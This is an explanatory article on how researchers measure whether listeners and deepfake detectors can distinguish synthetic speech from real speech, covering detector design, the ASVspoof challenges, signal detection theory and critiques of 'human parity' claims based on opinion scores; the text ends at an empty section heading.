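# Measuring whether listeners and detectors can tell AI-generated speech from real speech

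## Synthetic speech, detectors and listeners: the basics

Synthetic speech, which technical papers call "spoofed" or "deepfake", is speech that a computer program has produced or altered. Genuine speech, or "bona fide" speech, is a recording of a person talking. Computers have been producing speech for more than fifty years, and for most of that time people could easily hear the difference. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) write in *ASVspoof 5* that human listeners can no longer tell the two apart. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, also call current synthetic voices indistinguishable from real speech, yet they cite an experiment in which listeners spotted the fakes about 73% of the time. The claim and the experimental result can't both be true in the same sense, so much depends on what people measure when they say "indistinguishable".

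A father who receives an eight-second voicemail in which a young woman asks him for money, as his daughter, can judge by ear whether the voice is real. He could also run the file through a detector, a program that scores how likely a recording is to be genuine. To learn how far to trust either judgment, researchers collect many recordings whose origin they already know, give them to listeners or detectors, and count the mistakes. Developers of speech systems run a different kind of test, in which listeners rate how good a voice sounds. People often cite those ratings as if they also showed whether a voice can be told apart from a real person's.

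### How programs produce speech

Text-to-speech systems turn written words into audio, usually in the three stages that Sun and colleagues describe. The first stage turns the text into a string of speech sounds. An acoustic model then turns those sounds into a description of the audio, often a mel spectrogram, which is a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. Finally, a vocoder turns this description into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

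Voice conversion starts with a recording of someone other than the person being imitated. The program separates the words and intonation from the qualities that identify the speaker, then rebuilds the same words with the imitated person's qualities. If the voicemail came from a system like this, someone other than the daughter spoke every word of it, but researchers still count the result as synthetic.

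Voice cloning is text-to-speech that imitates a particular person's voice. A speaker encoder converts a sample of that voice into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the acoustic model uses when it generates new speech. Early cloning needed a large set of recordings and new training for every voice. With embeddings, a system can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio without retraining, which researchers call "zero-shot" cloning.

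Systems also differ in the machinery inside. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested listeners on the output of 138 systems, which they sorted into ten groups. These are the ones that matter most:

- **Sequence-to-sequence** systems such as Tacotron 2 take in the text and write out the spectrogram frame by frame, with a learned alignment to track the position in the text. On long inputs the alignment can drift, and the voice skips or repeats words.
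- **Diffusion** systems such as Grad-TTS and StyleTTS 2 start from random noise and remove it a little at a time, guided by the text, until speech remains. The many steps make them slow.
- **Flow matching**, the method in F5-TTS and CosyVoice, also goes from noise to speech. During training the network sees points on the straight line between a sample of noise and a piece of real speech, and learns the direction and speed of travel at each point. To generate, a solver starts from new noise and follows those directions.
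- **Language models over audio codes**, such as VALL-E and Bark, treat speech as a kind of text. A codec compresses audio into a sequence of discrete codes, the model predicts the next code from the ones before it, and a decoder turns the codes back into sound.
- **Commercial services** such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI sell speech over the internet and keep their designs private. This is really a business category, and its members may work in any of the ways above.

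*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a codec that cuts speech into 12.5 frames a second and represents each with 16 audio codes. The first code carries mostly what the speaker is saying, and the other 15 add acoustic detail. A second of speech takes 200 codes, few enough for a language model to produce them as fast as someone can listen.

The families are also merging. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system in which a language model works through a coarse spectrogram step by step while a flow-matching component generates the content of each step. Any finding that flow-matching systems are easier to spot therefore applies to the systems tested and may not hold for others with that label.

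Voice-cloning systems are easy to obtain. The Qwen Team's models clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone download, modify and resell them. Commercial services could check for consent, but in March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The investigators used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. According to IT Brew (2025), those four services only required them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

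Criminals use synthetic speech for fraud. PPC Land reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 about schemes involving AI, with losses of more than $893 million, out of about $20.9 billion in all reported losses. The AI figures cover more than voice fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists voice clones alongside fake profiles, identity documents and videos. The count also can't include victims who never suspected that they were talking to a program.

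### Natural, like this person, or real?

People conflate three questions when they discuss how good a synthetic voice is: Does it sound natural? Does it sound like the intended speaker? Is it real?

Naturalness is subjective, so researchers ask listeners to rate clips on a scale and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. Programs that predict these ratings save money, but Sun and colleagues note that the predictions don't perfectly match human judgment.

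Likeness to a person is usually measured by speaker similarity. A network turns the clone and a real sample of the target's voice into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and speaker similarity is the cosine similarity between them (1 when they point the same way). Guan and colleagues compare some twenty systems on this measure and on word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output. Their own system reaches a similarity of 0.753 and a word error rate of 1.15% on a standard English test. Those are good results, but the comparison does not test whether listeners or detectors can tell the output from real speech, so a system could lead on both measures and still be easy to detect.

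Whether a voice is real depends on where the recording came from, even if nobody can hear the difference. A real call over a bad line may sound robotic, and a recording of an impressionist is real speech even if it sounds exactly like a president. The Qwen Team's models can also create a voice from a written description, without a real person to imitate.

Sun and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Barrington, Cooper and Farid asked listeners two of these questions, using clones from a commercial system. Listeners took the clone and the real speaker for the same person around 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they answered correctly about 60% of the time. The 80% measures how often a clone passed as the right person, so it isn't the rate at which listeners mistook AI-generated speech for real speech.

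### How a detector reaches a verdict

Most current detectors follow what Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, call the standard recipe. For the voicemail it would go like this:

1. **Waveform.** The input is the raw audio, a list of 16,000 numbers for each second. Eight seconds make 128,000 numbers.
2. **Features.** A large pretrained speech model, the encoder, turns the list into a sequence of vectors, one for each short slice of the recording. A common choice is XLS-R. According to *HyperPotter* (2026), its pretraining data were 436,000 hours of genuine speech in 128 languages.
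3. **Pooling.** The program averages the vectors over time, so that a recording of any length ends up as a single vector of fixed size.
4. **Classifier.** A linear layer, which is just a set of weighted sums, turns that vector into one number for "real" and one for "fake", and a standard formula converts the pair into probabilities.
5. **Score.** The program reports one number for the whole recording. By the usual convention, a higher score means stronger support for "genuine".
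6. **Threshold and verdict.** Above the threshold, the verdict is "real". At or below it, "fake".

The verdict depends on the threshold as well as the score. If the voicemail scores 0.31, the verdict is "fake" with a threshold of 0.5 but "real" with a threshold of 0.3. In practice, somebody has to choose the threshold before the voicemail arrives.

Detector designs vary. Ge and colleagues adjust the encoder and the classifier together, while *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026) describes a small detector, designed for web browsers, that applies a simple linear classifier to pretrained features. Müller and Choong's detector replaces the linear layer with AASIST, a network that uses a graph to link patterns across time and frequency. In a newer design, a language model that accepts audio receives the recording with a written instruction, and the score comes from the relative weight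 the model gives to the words "real" and "fake". Ge and colleagues built a detector of this kind and found it no better at catching fake speech than the best standard detector in the same test.

Detectors of every design are trained on recordings labelled "real" or "fake". An algorithm adjusts the detector's weights to reduce a penalty that is largest when the detector is confidently wrong. XLS-R was pretrained only on genuine speech, so a detector built on it learns about fakes only from the labelled examples. A detector can therefore miss fake speech from a synthesis system that leaves different traces from those in its training examples.

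The frequencies a detector relies on also depend on its encoder. Ge and colleagues muted one frequency band at a time in recordings that mixed speech with background noises. For the detector built on XLS-R, muting everything below 800 Hz had the largest effect when the speech was fake, raising the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common) from 21% to 33%. For a detector built on Whisper, an encoder from a speech recognition system, muting the band between 7,200 and 8,000 Hz increased errors most. Traditional telephone lines don't carry that band, so a detector that relies on it would lose evidence on phone calls, where many voice scams happen.

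### Four outcomes and a trap in the vocabulary

A recording is either genuine or synthetic, and the answer is either "real" or "fake". The table applies to both the father and the detector.

| | Answer: "real" | Answer: "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine speech** | Correct | False alarm |
| **Synthetic speech** | Missed fake | Correct |

A listener or detector can call genuine speech fake, which is a false alarm, or call synthetic speech real, which is a missed fake. The false alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of genuine recordings, and the missed fake rate is the number of missed fakes divided by the number of synthetic recordings.

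Two detectors can have the same accuracy but make different kinds of errors. If a detector tested on 200 genuine and 200 synthetic clips wrongly flags 20 genuine clips and misses 50 fakes, its accuracy is 82.5%, with a false alarm rate of 10% and a missed fake rate of 25%. A second detector with 50 false alarms and 20 missed fakes has the same accuracy. A bank worried about fraud might prefer the second detector, but its honest customers would probably prefer the first because it wrongly flags fewer genuine voices.

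Researchers in the ASVspoof challenges, the main public tests of detectors, use "miss" and "false alarm" in the opposite sense to the table, so a reader who assumes the table's meanings will swap the two error rates. *ASVspoof 2021*, the evaluation plan by Delgado, Evans and colleagues (2021), defines the "miss" rate as the share of genuine clips that score at or below the threshold, which the table calls false alarms. Its "false alarm" rate is the share of synthetic clips that score above the threshold, which the table counts as missed fakes. This usage comes from speaker recognition, where the goal is to find the rightful speaker, so turning that speaker away is a miss.

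### ASVspoof

The name ASVspoof joins "automatic speaker verification" with "spoof". Speaker verification lets a bank, for example, check by voice that a caller is the customer, and synthetic speech is an obvious way to attack it. After a session on the problem at the Interspeech conference in 2013, researchers set up a series of public challenges, starting in 2015, to encourage work on defences. Protecting human listeners became a more explicit aim later. The 2021 round added a "speech deepfake" task that involved no verification system. Its other two tasks covered speech sent over telephone and internet-call networks, and replay attacks, where the attacker plays a recording of the real customer through a loudspeaker.

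The organisers publish labelled recordings, and teams use them to build detectors. The teams then receive recordings without labels, return one score for each, and the organisers work out the errors. The data come in parts with separate jobs. Teams train the detector on the training set and use the development set to compare versions and choose settings. The evaluation set is for the final test. For the detection task in ASVspoof 5, the latest round, Wang and colleagues give these sizes:

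| Part | Speakers | Genuine clips | Synthetic clips | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

No speaker or attack type appears in more than one part, so a detector can't do well in the final test by memorising voices or by recognising the quirks of a synthesis system it met in training. The test is still easier than real use in one respect, because the genuine speech in all three parts comes from a single English collection, though the speakers used their own equipment. The mixture is also artificial, with about four synthetic clips for every genuine one in the evaluation set. That ratio is convenient for counting errors, but it isn't an estimate of how many voicemails are fake.

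Pretrained encoders make it harder to keep training and test data separate, because an encoder trained on a large amount of public audio may already have processed the voices in the final test. ASVspoof 5 dealt with this by running two versions of the challenge. In the closed version, teams could train their detectors only on the challenge's own training set. In the open version, they could also use outside models whose training data did not overlap with the evaluation set. The rules excluded encoders trained on LibriLight, a large public collection of speech, because it includes some of the evaluation speakers.

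## What it means for synthetic speech to be indistinguishable

Whether anyone can tell a clone from the real voice depends on the listener and the circumstances as well as on the clone. The father has known his daughter's voice for years, but he has only eight seconds of it, over a phone line. A stranger with ten minutes of clean audio could reach a different verdict on the same cloning program. So before anyone can test a claim that synthetic speech is indistinguishable from real speech, the claim has to specify:

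- two distributions of recordings, meaning which real and which fake recordings could turn up and how often (here, the voicemails that the daughter might leave and those that a program might produce in her voice);
- an observer, who may be a person or a detector;
- the amount of audio that the observer gets;
- the channel, which is everything the audio passes through on the way, such as a phone line or a compressed file format.

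Under those conditions, the fakes are indistinguishable if the observer answers "real" to fake recordings exactly as often as to real ones.

### The best possible observer

Suppose real and fake recordings are equally common. Any fixed way of answering amounts to a list of the recordings that the observer would call real. Write *P* for the share of real recordings on that list and *Q* for the share of fake recordings on it. The observer is right about *P* of the real recordings and 1 − *Q* of the fakes, so:

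accuracy = ½*P* + ½(1 − *Q*) = ½ + ½(*P* − *Q*)

The best list makes *P* − *Q* as large as possible. That largest value is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + total variation distance)/2.

Suppose clips come in only three kinds. Among real clips, 50% are clean, 45% contain an audible breath and 5% contain a click. Among fakes, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The best rule is to answer "real" to a breath and "fake" to a click, and either answer to a clean clip works equally well. The total variation distance is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, so no observer can be right more than 57.5% of the time on average.

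A listening test can show that the total variation distance is at least a certain size, but it can't show that the distance is small. In the experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, listeners answered correctly about 60% of the time. If half of their clips were real, the distance was at least about 0.2. Even if the listeners had scored 50%, a better listener or a detector might still have been able to distinguish the real clips from the synthetic ones.

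Sending real and fake recordings through the same channel, such as a phone line, can make them harder to tell apart. It never increases the distance between them, because an observer with the original files could always simulate the channel first.

The total variation bound allows for an observer with unlimited computing power, which is a very demanding standard. At 16 bits each, the 128,000 numbers in the voicemail take up about two million bits. Suppose a cloning program starts from a random seed of 64 bits. For any given sentence it can produce at most 2⁶⁴ recordings, a minute fraction of those that a real speaker and microphone could produce. An observer with a copy of the program and unlimited time could generate all of them and check whether the voicemail was among them. The total variation distance is then close to 1, even if the clone would fool everyone alive. (Noise on the phone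 line would spoil the exact match, so here too the channel matters.)

Cryptographers have the same problem with random numbers that a program expands from a short seed, and they solve it by limiting the observer's computing time. They call two distributions computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm can achieve more than a negligible *P* − *Q*. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter, such as key length. "Negligible" means that the gap eventually becomes smaller than one over any polynomial in that parameter.

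Speech systems have no security parameter to increase, and nobody has proved that telling their output from real speech is computationally hard. But a claim that synthetic speech is indistinguishable can still be limited to certain observers. For example, researchers could test the claim that no untrained listener, and no detector that runs on a phone, achieves a *P* − *Q* above 0.05 on eight-second voicemails, though a better detector could refute it as soon as next year.

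### Why the amount of audio matters

Weak evidence adds up across clips. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 0.3 for single clips, meaning that the average real clip and the average fake clip lie 0.3 standard deviations apart on the observer's internal scale. If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages. Accuracy is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For one clip, that is Φ(0.15), or about 56%.

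Suppose the observer instead hears *n* clips that are either all real or all fake, and averages the evidence. The gap between real and fake stays at 0.3, but the random variation in the average shrinks by a factor of √*n*, so d′ grows to 0.3√*n*. That is 1.5 for 25 clips and 3 for 100.

| Clips heard | Accuracy if clips are independent | Accuracy if their evidence has a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
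| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 25 | 77% | 66% |
| 100 | 93% | 68% |

A developer could report that listeners barely beat guessing on this system, while an investigator with 100 clips from one suspicious account reports 93% accuracy. Both could be right because accuracy depends on how much audio the observer hears, so a claim that synthetic speech is indistinguishable is ambiguous unless it states that amount.

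The middle column assumes that each clip provides independent evidence, but in practice clips often don't. If the daughter has a cold and a cheap microphone, every message from her will sound a little artificial, and hearing more of them won't correct the mistake. If the evidence from any two clips has correlation ρ, d′ becomes 0.3√(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)). Even at ρ = 0.1, accuracy stays below 69% however many clips the observer hears.

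Dependence between clips can also make detection easier. A program might produce perfect speech but say "call me back" in exactly the same way every time. One clip wouldn't be enough to detect it, but two would, because people never repeat themselves that precisely.

The length of a recording also affects how easily listeners can tell synthetic speech from real speech. King (2026) points out in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that listening tests almost always use short, isolated sentences, partly to avoid tiring the listeners. A drifting voice or accent is much harder to notice in samples that short.

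### What opinion scores measure

*TTSDS2* (2025) describes three tests that developers usually choose from when they ask listeners to rate voices. For a mean opinion score (MOS), listeners rate clips one at a time from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). For a comparative score (CMOS), they hear two clips and rate one against the other from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). This is useful when systems are so good that their MOS ratings cluster near the top of the scale. For a similarity score (SMOS), listeners rate how alike two voices sound on a five-point scale.

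Two sets of recordings can have the same average rating and still be distinguishable. Suppose listeners rate every fake clip 4, half of the real clips 3 because of background noise, and the other half 5. Both sets average 4, but a listener who labels every clip they would rate 4 as fake, and the rest as real, will be right every time.

Listeners in these tests may not be thinking about whether a voice is real. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) told listeners that each voice was computer-generated and asked them to rate its quality, although five of the 11 top-rated "systems" in the collection were recordings of people. That is a reasonable way to study quality ratings, but the scores can't show that anyone mistook a program for a person.

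A system's rating depends partly on which other systems are in the test, because listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear. Researchers call this range-equalizing bias. One study started from a large test in which listeners had rated 187 systems together, then ran new tests on the best 93, 46, 23 and 11. In the original test, nobody gave a sample from the top 11 systems a 1, the lowest score. When new listeners heard only those 11, many samples got a 1, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points.

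The wide range of quality had also hidden differences between good systems. Among the 55 possible pairs of the top 11 systems, the original test found only two statistically significant differences, while the test with 11 systems found 25. So including very poor systems in a listening test makes listeners less likely to distinguish the best synthetic voice from a human one, whether or not the developer intends it.

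King says readers should ignore any MOS presented as an absolute value or compared with one from a different test. He calls the whole method "no longer fit for purpose", although he has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007, and that series of public listening tests made MOS the standard measure. He also objects that listeners usually get no definition of "naturalness", so they probably confuse it with audio quality. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends that researchers report the exact question, the scale and the number of listeners, and watch for differences in volume, which affect how natural a clip sounds.

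Mean opinion scores (MOS) do have some support. *QualiSpeech* (2025) proposes written descriptions of what is wrong with a clip, but still prefers MOS for simply comparing the quality of two samples. In Cooper and Yamagishi's data, listeners who heard only the best systems still chose high ratings more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. A MOS is probably adequate for choosing between two versions of a product in one test with the same listeners, but it becomes a problem when someone uses it to show that a synthetic voice equals a human one.

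### How developers inferred "human parity"

Tacotron 2, Google's sequence-to-sequence system, is an early example. In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) had at least eight people rate each of 100 test sentences. The synthetic speech scored 4.526 ± 0.066 and the real recordings 4.582 ± 0.053, which the researchers describe as comparable.

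Shen and colleagues also ran a side-by-side test, with 800 ratings on 100 pairs, and raters slightly preferred real speech. The average was −0.270, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to −0.12, so the preference was statistically significant. In their comments, raters mainly cited occasional mispronunciations. The system also had an easy task, since it imitated one professional speaker from 24.6 hours of her recordings.

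*ASVspoof 5* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that listeners can no longer distinguish synthetic from genuine speech, and cites only this paper as evidence. The paper doesn't support that claim, because its raters never had to say which clips were real, and they tended to prefer the human version of a sentence when they heard both. The claim might be true of newer systems, but it needs different evidence.

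*NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines "human-level quality" on a test set as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of a system's speech and those of the recordings. The test requires at least 50 sentences, with more than 20 native speakers comparing the synthetic and recorded versions of each. The comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) must be close to zero, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired ratings lean one way, must give a p-value above 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really none. The paper's own system had a CMOS of −0.01, with a p-value of 0.69.

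Requiring side-by-side comparison was an improvement because it can detect differences that separate ratings miss, as results for an older system called VITS show. On separate ratings, VITS scored 4.49 and the recordings scored 4.52 (p = 0.24), so VITS would have passed as human-level. On side-by-side comparison with the recordings, it scored −0.19 (p = 0.0003).

The NaturalSpeech result also depends on which recordings count as real speech. According to a footnote, the judges excluded human recordings with strange rhythms. Without that exclusion, the synthetic speech scored 0.09 better than the human speech. People sometimes speak with strange rhythms, so the exclusion changes the distribution of human speech in the comparison. Excluding these recordings made the human speech harder to match, but a detector would have to handle them too.

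Later papers were less strict. *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023) counts a CMOS difference of 0.04 as "on par", and *NaturalSpeech 3* (2024) infers human-level naturalness from a score of −0.08. Yet when Tan and colleagues removed one component from the original system and its score fell by 0.06, they took the drop as evidence that the component helped. If a difference of that size is meaningful when comparing versions of a system, it can't be treated as negligible when comparing synthetic speech with human speech.

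*VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines "human parity" differently. To reach it, the Microsoft system had to score above the real recordings on naturalness, similarity to the speaker and a measure of how accurately it says the words. On 40 sentences from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, its CMOS was +0.033, reported without a margin of error or a significance test. Its similarity score was 4.61, against 4.13 for the speakers' own recordings.

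The results were less consistent on VCTK, a collection with more varied accents. With a three-second sample of the target's voice, the system scored 0.207 higher than the recordings on naturalness. With a ten-second sample, it again scored higher on naturalness, but its similarity score was 3.95, against 4.74 for the recordings. A variant that processes audio codes in pairs scored 4.26 on similarity.

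This definition has a more basic problem. If listeners reliably prefer the synthetic clip, they can tell the two apart, because they could find the fake by picking the clip that sounds better. King thinks careless test design is the most likely reason when synthetic speech outscores real speech. The experimenters may have used a noisy recording of real speech, or cut a sentence out of a longer recording, so that its intonation sounds wrong by itself.

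More recently, Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues concluded in *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Interspeech conference, 2025) that ElevenLabs achieved "human speech-like performance". Twenty-eight British listeners rated the naturalness of six versions of each short clip from 0 to 100, including the human original and clones from ElevenLabs and two other systems. Their ratings of the human voice and the ElevenLabs clone did not differ significantly (p = 0.312).

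That p-value of 0.312 includes a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to limit false discoveries when researchers make many at once. Six versions make 15 pairs, so the uncorrected p-value is about 0.02, and the test statistic in the paper gives about the same figure. If the researchers had compared only ElevenLabs with the human voice, they would probably have reported a significant difference. The correction is a sensible precaution when claiming a difference, but it makes equality easier to claim.

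Ratings also depend on who is listening. According to King, speech experts in the 2019 Blizzard Challenge judged one system to be as natural as recorded speech, but the other groups of listeners did not.

### How to test for equality

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Small tests, vague questions and distracted listeners all make a significant result less likely, so poor experiments more easily meet a standard of indistinguishability based on non-significance.

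An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the difference is big enough to matter, and the data have to rule that out. For a listening test in which half of the clips are real, it could work like this:

1. Before collecting any data, the researchers choose a margin. Suppose they decide that accuracy between 45% and 55% is close enough to guessing. (Accuracy well below 50% also counts as a difference, since listeners who are usually wrong can hear something.)
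2. They collect the judgments and calculate a 90% confidence interval for accuracy. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.
3. They declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

Here are two invented experiments, one small and one large:

| | Small experiment | Large experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 54 of 100 (54%) | 2,080 of 4,000 (52%) |
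| p-value for a difference from 50% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 90% confidence interval | 45.8% to 62.2% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| Significant difference? | No | Yes |
| Equivalent within the margin? | No | Yes |

Reasoning in the style of NaturalSpeech would take the small experiment as support for parity and the large one as refuting it. The equivalence test gives the opposite answers, which are more sensible. The small experiment can't rule out that listeners are right 62% of the time. The large one shows that listeners can hear some difference, but that it helps them very little on a single clip.

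These calculations treat every judgment as independent. If 100 people each judge the same 40 clips, the 4,000 judgments are not independent, because some listeners are better at the task and some clips are easier, so the true interval is usually wider. *MOS vs. AB* (2023), a Google study that repeated both opinion-score and preference tests, uses "clustered" standard errors, which account for this kind of grouping.

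Researchers also have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the result they want. The 90% interval for Tacotron 2's side-by-side score, based on 800 ratings, runs from about −0.40 to −0.14, so the system fails with a margin of 0.3 but passes with a margin of 0.5.

The right margin depends on how the speech will be used. An accuracy of 55% on one clip corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25. An observer with that ability who hears 100 independent clips from the same source will correctly judge whether the source is real or synthetic about 90% of the time. A margin that suits a single voicemail would therefore be far too wide for a podcast.

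## Separating a listener's ability from a listener's suspicion

Suppose the father reads about voice scams and decides to treat every voicemail as fake. He would score 100% on a test with only synthetic clips and 50% on a test where half the clips were real, without listening to any of them. Percent correct therefore depends both on how well a listener hears the difference between real and fake speech and on how ready the listener is to answer "fake".

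### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates a listener's ability from their suspicion. It assumes that every clip gives the listener some impression of fakeness, that fakes give a stronger impression on average, and that the listener answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of fakes that the listener calls fake, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of real clips that the listener calls fake.

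The formulas use a function called z, which turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. z(*p*) is the point with a share *p* of the curve below it, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas for sensitivity and criterion:

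d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]/2

The sensitivity d′ is, as before, the gap between the average real clip and the average fake. It is 0 for a listener who calls real and fake clips "fake" equally often. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative for a listener who leans towards "fake" and positive for one who leans towards "real".

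Here are three invented listeners with the same ability, tested on equal numbers of real and fake clips:

| Listener | Fakes called fake (*H*) | Real clips called fake (*F*) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 93% | 69% | 62% | 1 | −1 |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1 | 0 |
| Trusting | 31% | 7% | 62% | 1 | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the fakes would conclude that the suspicious listener was three times as good as the trusting one.

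Researchers have mistaken suspicion for ability when evaluating training. The Bad News Game teaches players to spot misinformation, and an early study found that playing it lowered their belief in false tweets. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications with more true tweets added. Belief in the false tweets fell again, but belief in the true ones fell by the same or nearly the same amount.

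Published values of c aren't always directly comparable, because some researchers treat the human voice as the signal to detect, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. The formulas also assume that listeners' impressions of real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers can't test this assumption with yes-or-no answers, and that equal widths are often doubtful. If the widths differ, a change in suspicion alone can shift d′ a little.

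### Have listeners become more suspicious?

Müller and Choong ran their listening test as an online game. A player heard one clip, replayed it as often as they liked and answered "real" or "fake". The screen then revealed the truth, along with the verdict of a detector. The game copied one that Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, had used with older synthesis systems, so that the two sets of results could be compared:

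| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Synthesis systems | 13 | 138 |
| Accuracy on fakes | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy on real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Listeners' accuracy on fakes barely changed, but their accuracy on real speech fell by 8.6 percentage points. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing synthesis artifacts but have become more suspicious of everything they hear. They call this a "skepticism shift" and consider it a danger in itself, since courts and journalists rely on people believing genuine recordings.

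Neither paper reports the last two rows of the table, but they follow from the published percentages. In 2026, *H* was 71.2% and *F* was 35.9%. That gives z values of 0.56 and −0.36, so d′ is 0.92 and c is −0.10. By this calculation, listeners became slightly more inclined to answer "fake", but their measured sensitivity also fell.

If only suspicion had changed, players should have caught more fakes in 2026 than in 2021. At the old d′ of 1.21, a listener who wrongly rejects 35.9% of real clips would catch about 80% of fakes, but the 2026 players caught 71%. Their extra suspicion made up for most of the loss in sensitivity, which is why accuracy on fakes looks stable.

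Some of the fall in accuracy on real speech would have happened without extra suspicion. As fakes come closer to real speech, the halfway point between them also moves closer to real speech, so a listener who stays neutral will call more real clips fake. With a d′ of 0.92 and a c of 0, accuracy would be about 68% on both kinds of clip. Lower sensitivity therefore accounts for around five of the 8.6 points, and the lean towards "fake" accounts for fewer than four.

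The second reading fits the published figures better, but it relies on pooling everyone's answers, which can make d′ too low. If two listeners each have a d′ of 2, but one is very suspicious (c = −1) and the other very trusting (c = 1), together they catch 74% of fakes and wrongly reject 26% of real clips, which gives a pooled d′ of only 1.28. If players in 2026 disagreed more than those in 2021 about how suspicious to be, the pooled d′ would fall even if nobody got worse at telling fakes from real clips. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend pooling only listeners with similar sensitivity and bias. Müller and Choong have released every judgment with an anonymous player number, as *human perception audio deepfake 2026*, so anyone could calculate d′ and c for each player who played enough rounds.

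### What else changed between the two games

Neither reading accounts for other differences between the 2021 and 2026 games. In 2021 all of the real speech came from one collection, ASVspoof 2019. In 2026 it came from ASVspoof 5, from clips of public figures found online (In-The-Wild), and from LJSpeech, in which one woman reads aloud from books. Some of these recordings may sound less natural than the old ones. LJSpeech is also a standard training set for speech synthesis, and many of the system names in the released data include its name. Players therefore heard both this reader and programs imitating her, and anyone who had learned to recognise her voice as fake would have been wrong about the real clips of her.

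The fakes also differed, and the game didn't play them equally often. To avoid wasting rounds on obvious fakes, it gave each system a weight of 1 − accuracy/(1 + ε), where accuracy is how often players had detected that system's fakes so far and ε is a small constant (0.03 in the 2021 game). A system that players detected 60% of the time came up about five times as often as one they detected 95% of the time. In 2021, players detected one system more than 99% of the time, and two others, based on Tacotron 2 and WaveNet, only about 50% to 60%. The average accuracy on fakes therefore depends heavily on which systems were available and how strongly the game favored the difficult ones.

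The mix of real and fake clips is also odd. According to the paper, each clip had a 50% chance of being real. But in 2026, accuracy was 71.2% on fakes and 64.1% on real clips, which gives the reported overall accuracy of 68.7% only if about 65% of the judgments were on fakes. Real clips don't seem to have been removed afterwards, because the sample of 100 judgments on the dataset's page has only 25 real clips and no gaps in the players' round numbers. A player who answered "fake" every time would have scored about 65%. Since the game revealed the answer after each round, players could have noticed that "fake" was usually right and chosen it more often. That would be a sensible response to the game, and wouldn't mean that they had become more distrustful of voices in daily life, where fakes are much rarer.

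The players may also have differed. People chose to take part, and some may have played both games. The 2021 analysis kept only players with at least ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis required only five. Players judged about 32 clips each on average in 2021 and 20 in 2026, so the later group had less practice.

Other evidence for a general rise in suspicion is mixed. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people on equal numbers of human voices and clones, without feedback during the main task. The listeners leaned slightly towards answering "real" (c = 0.07, with fakes as the signal) and were poor at telling the clones from the human voices (d′ = 0.20). Ivory and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that real voices seem less real when heard beside good clones than beside cruder synthetic speech.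 If so, better fakes alone could make players doubt real clips during a game, and that doubt might not last after the game ends.

### Which systems fooled players, and whether practice helped

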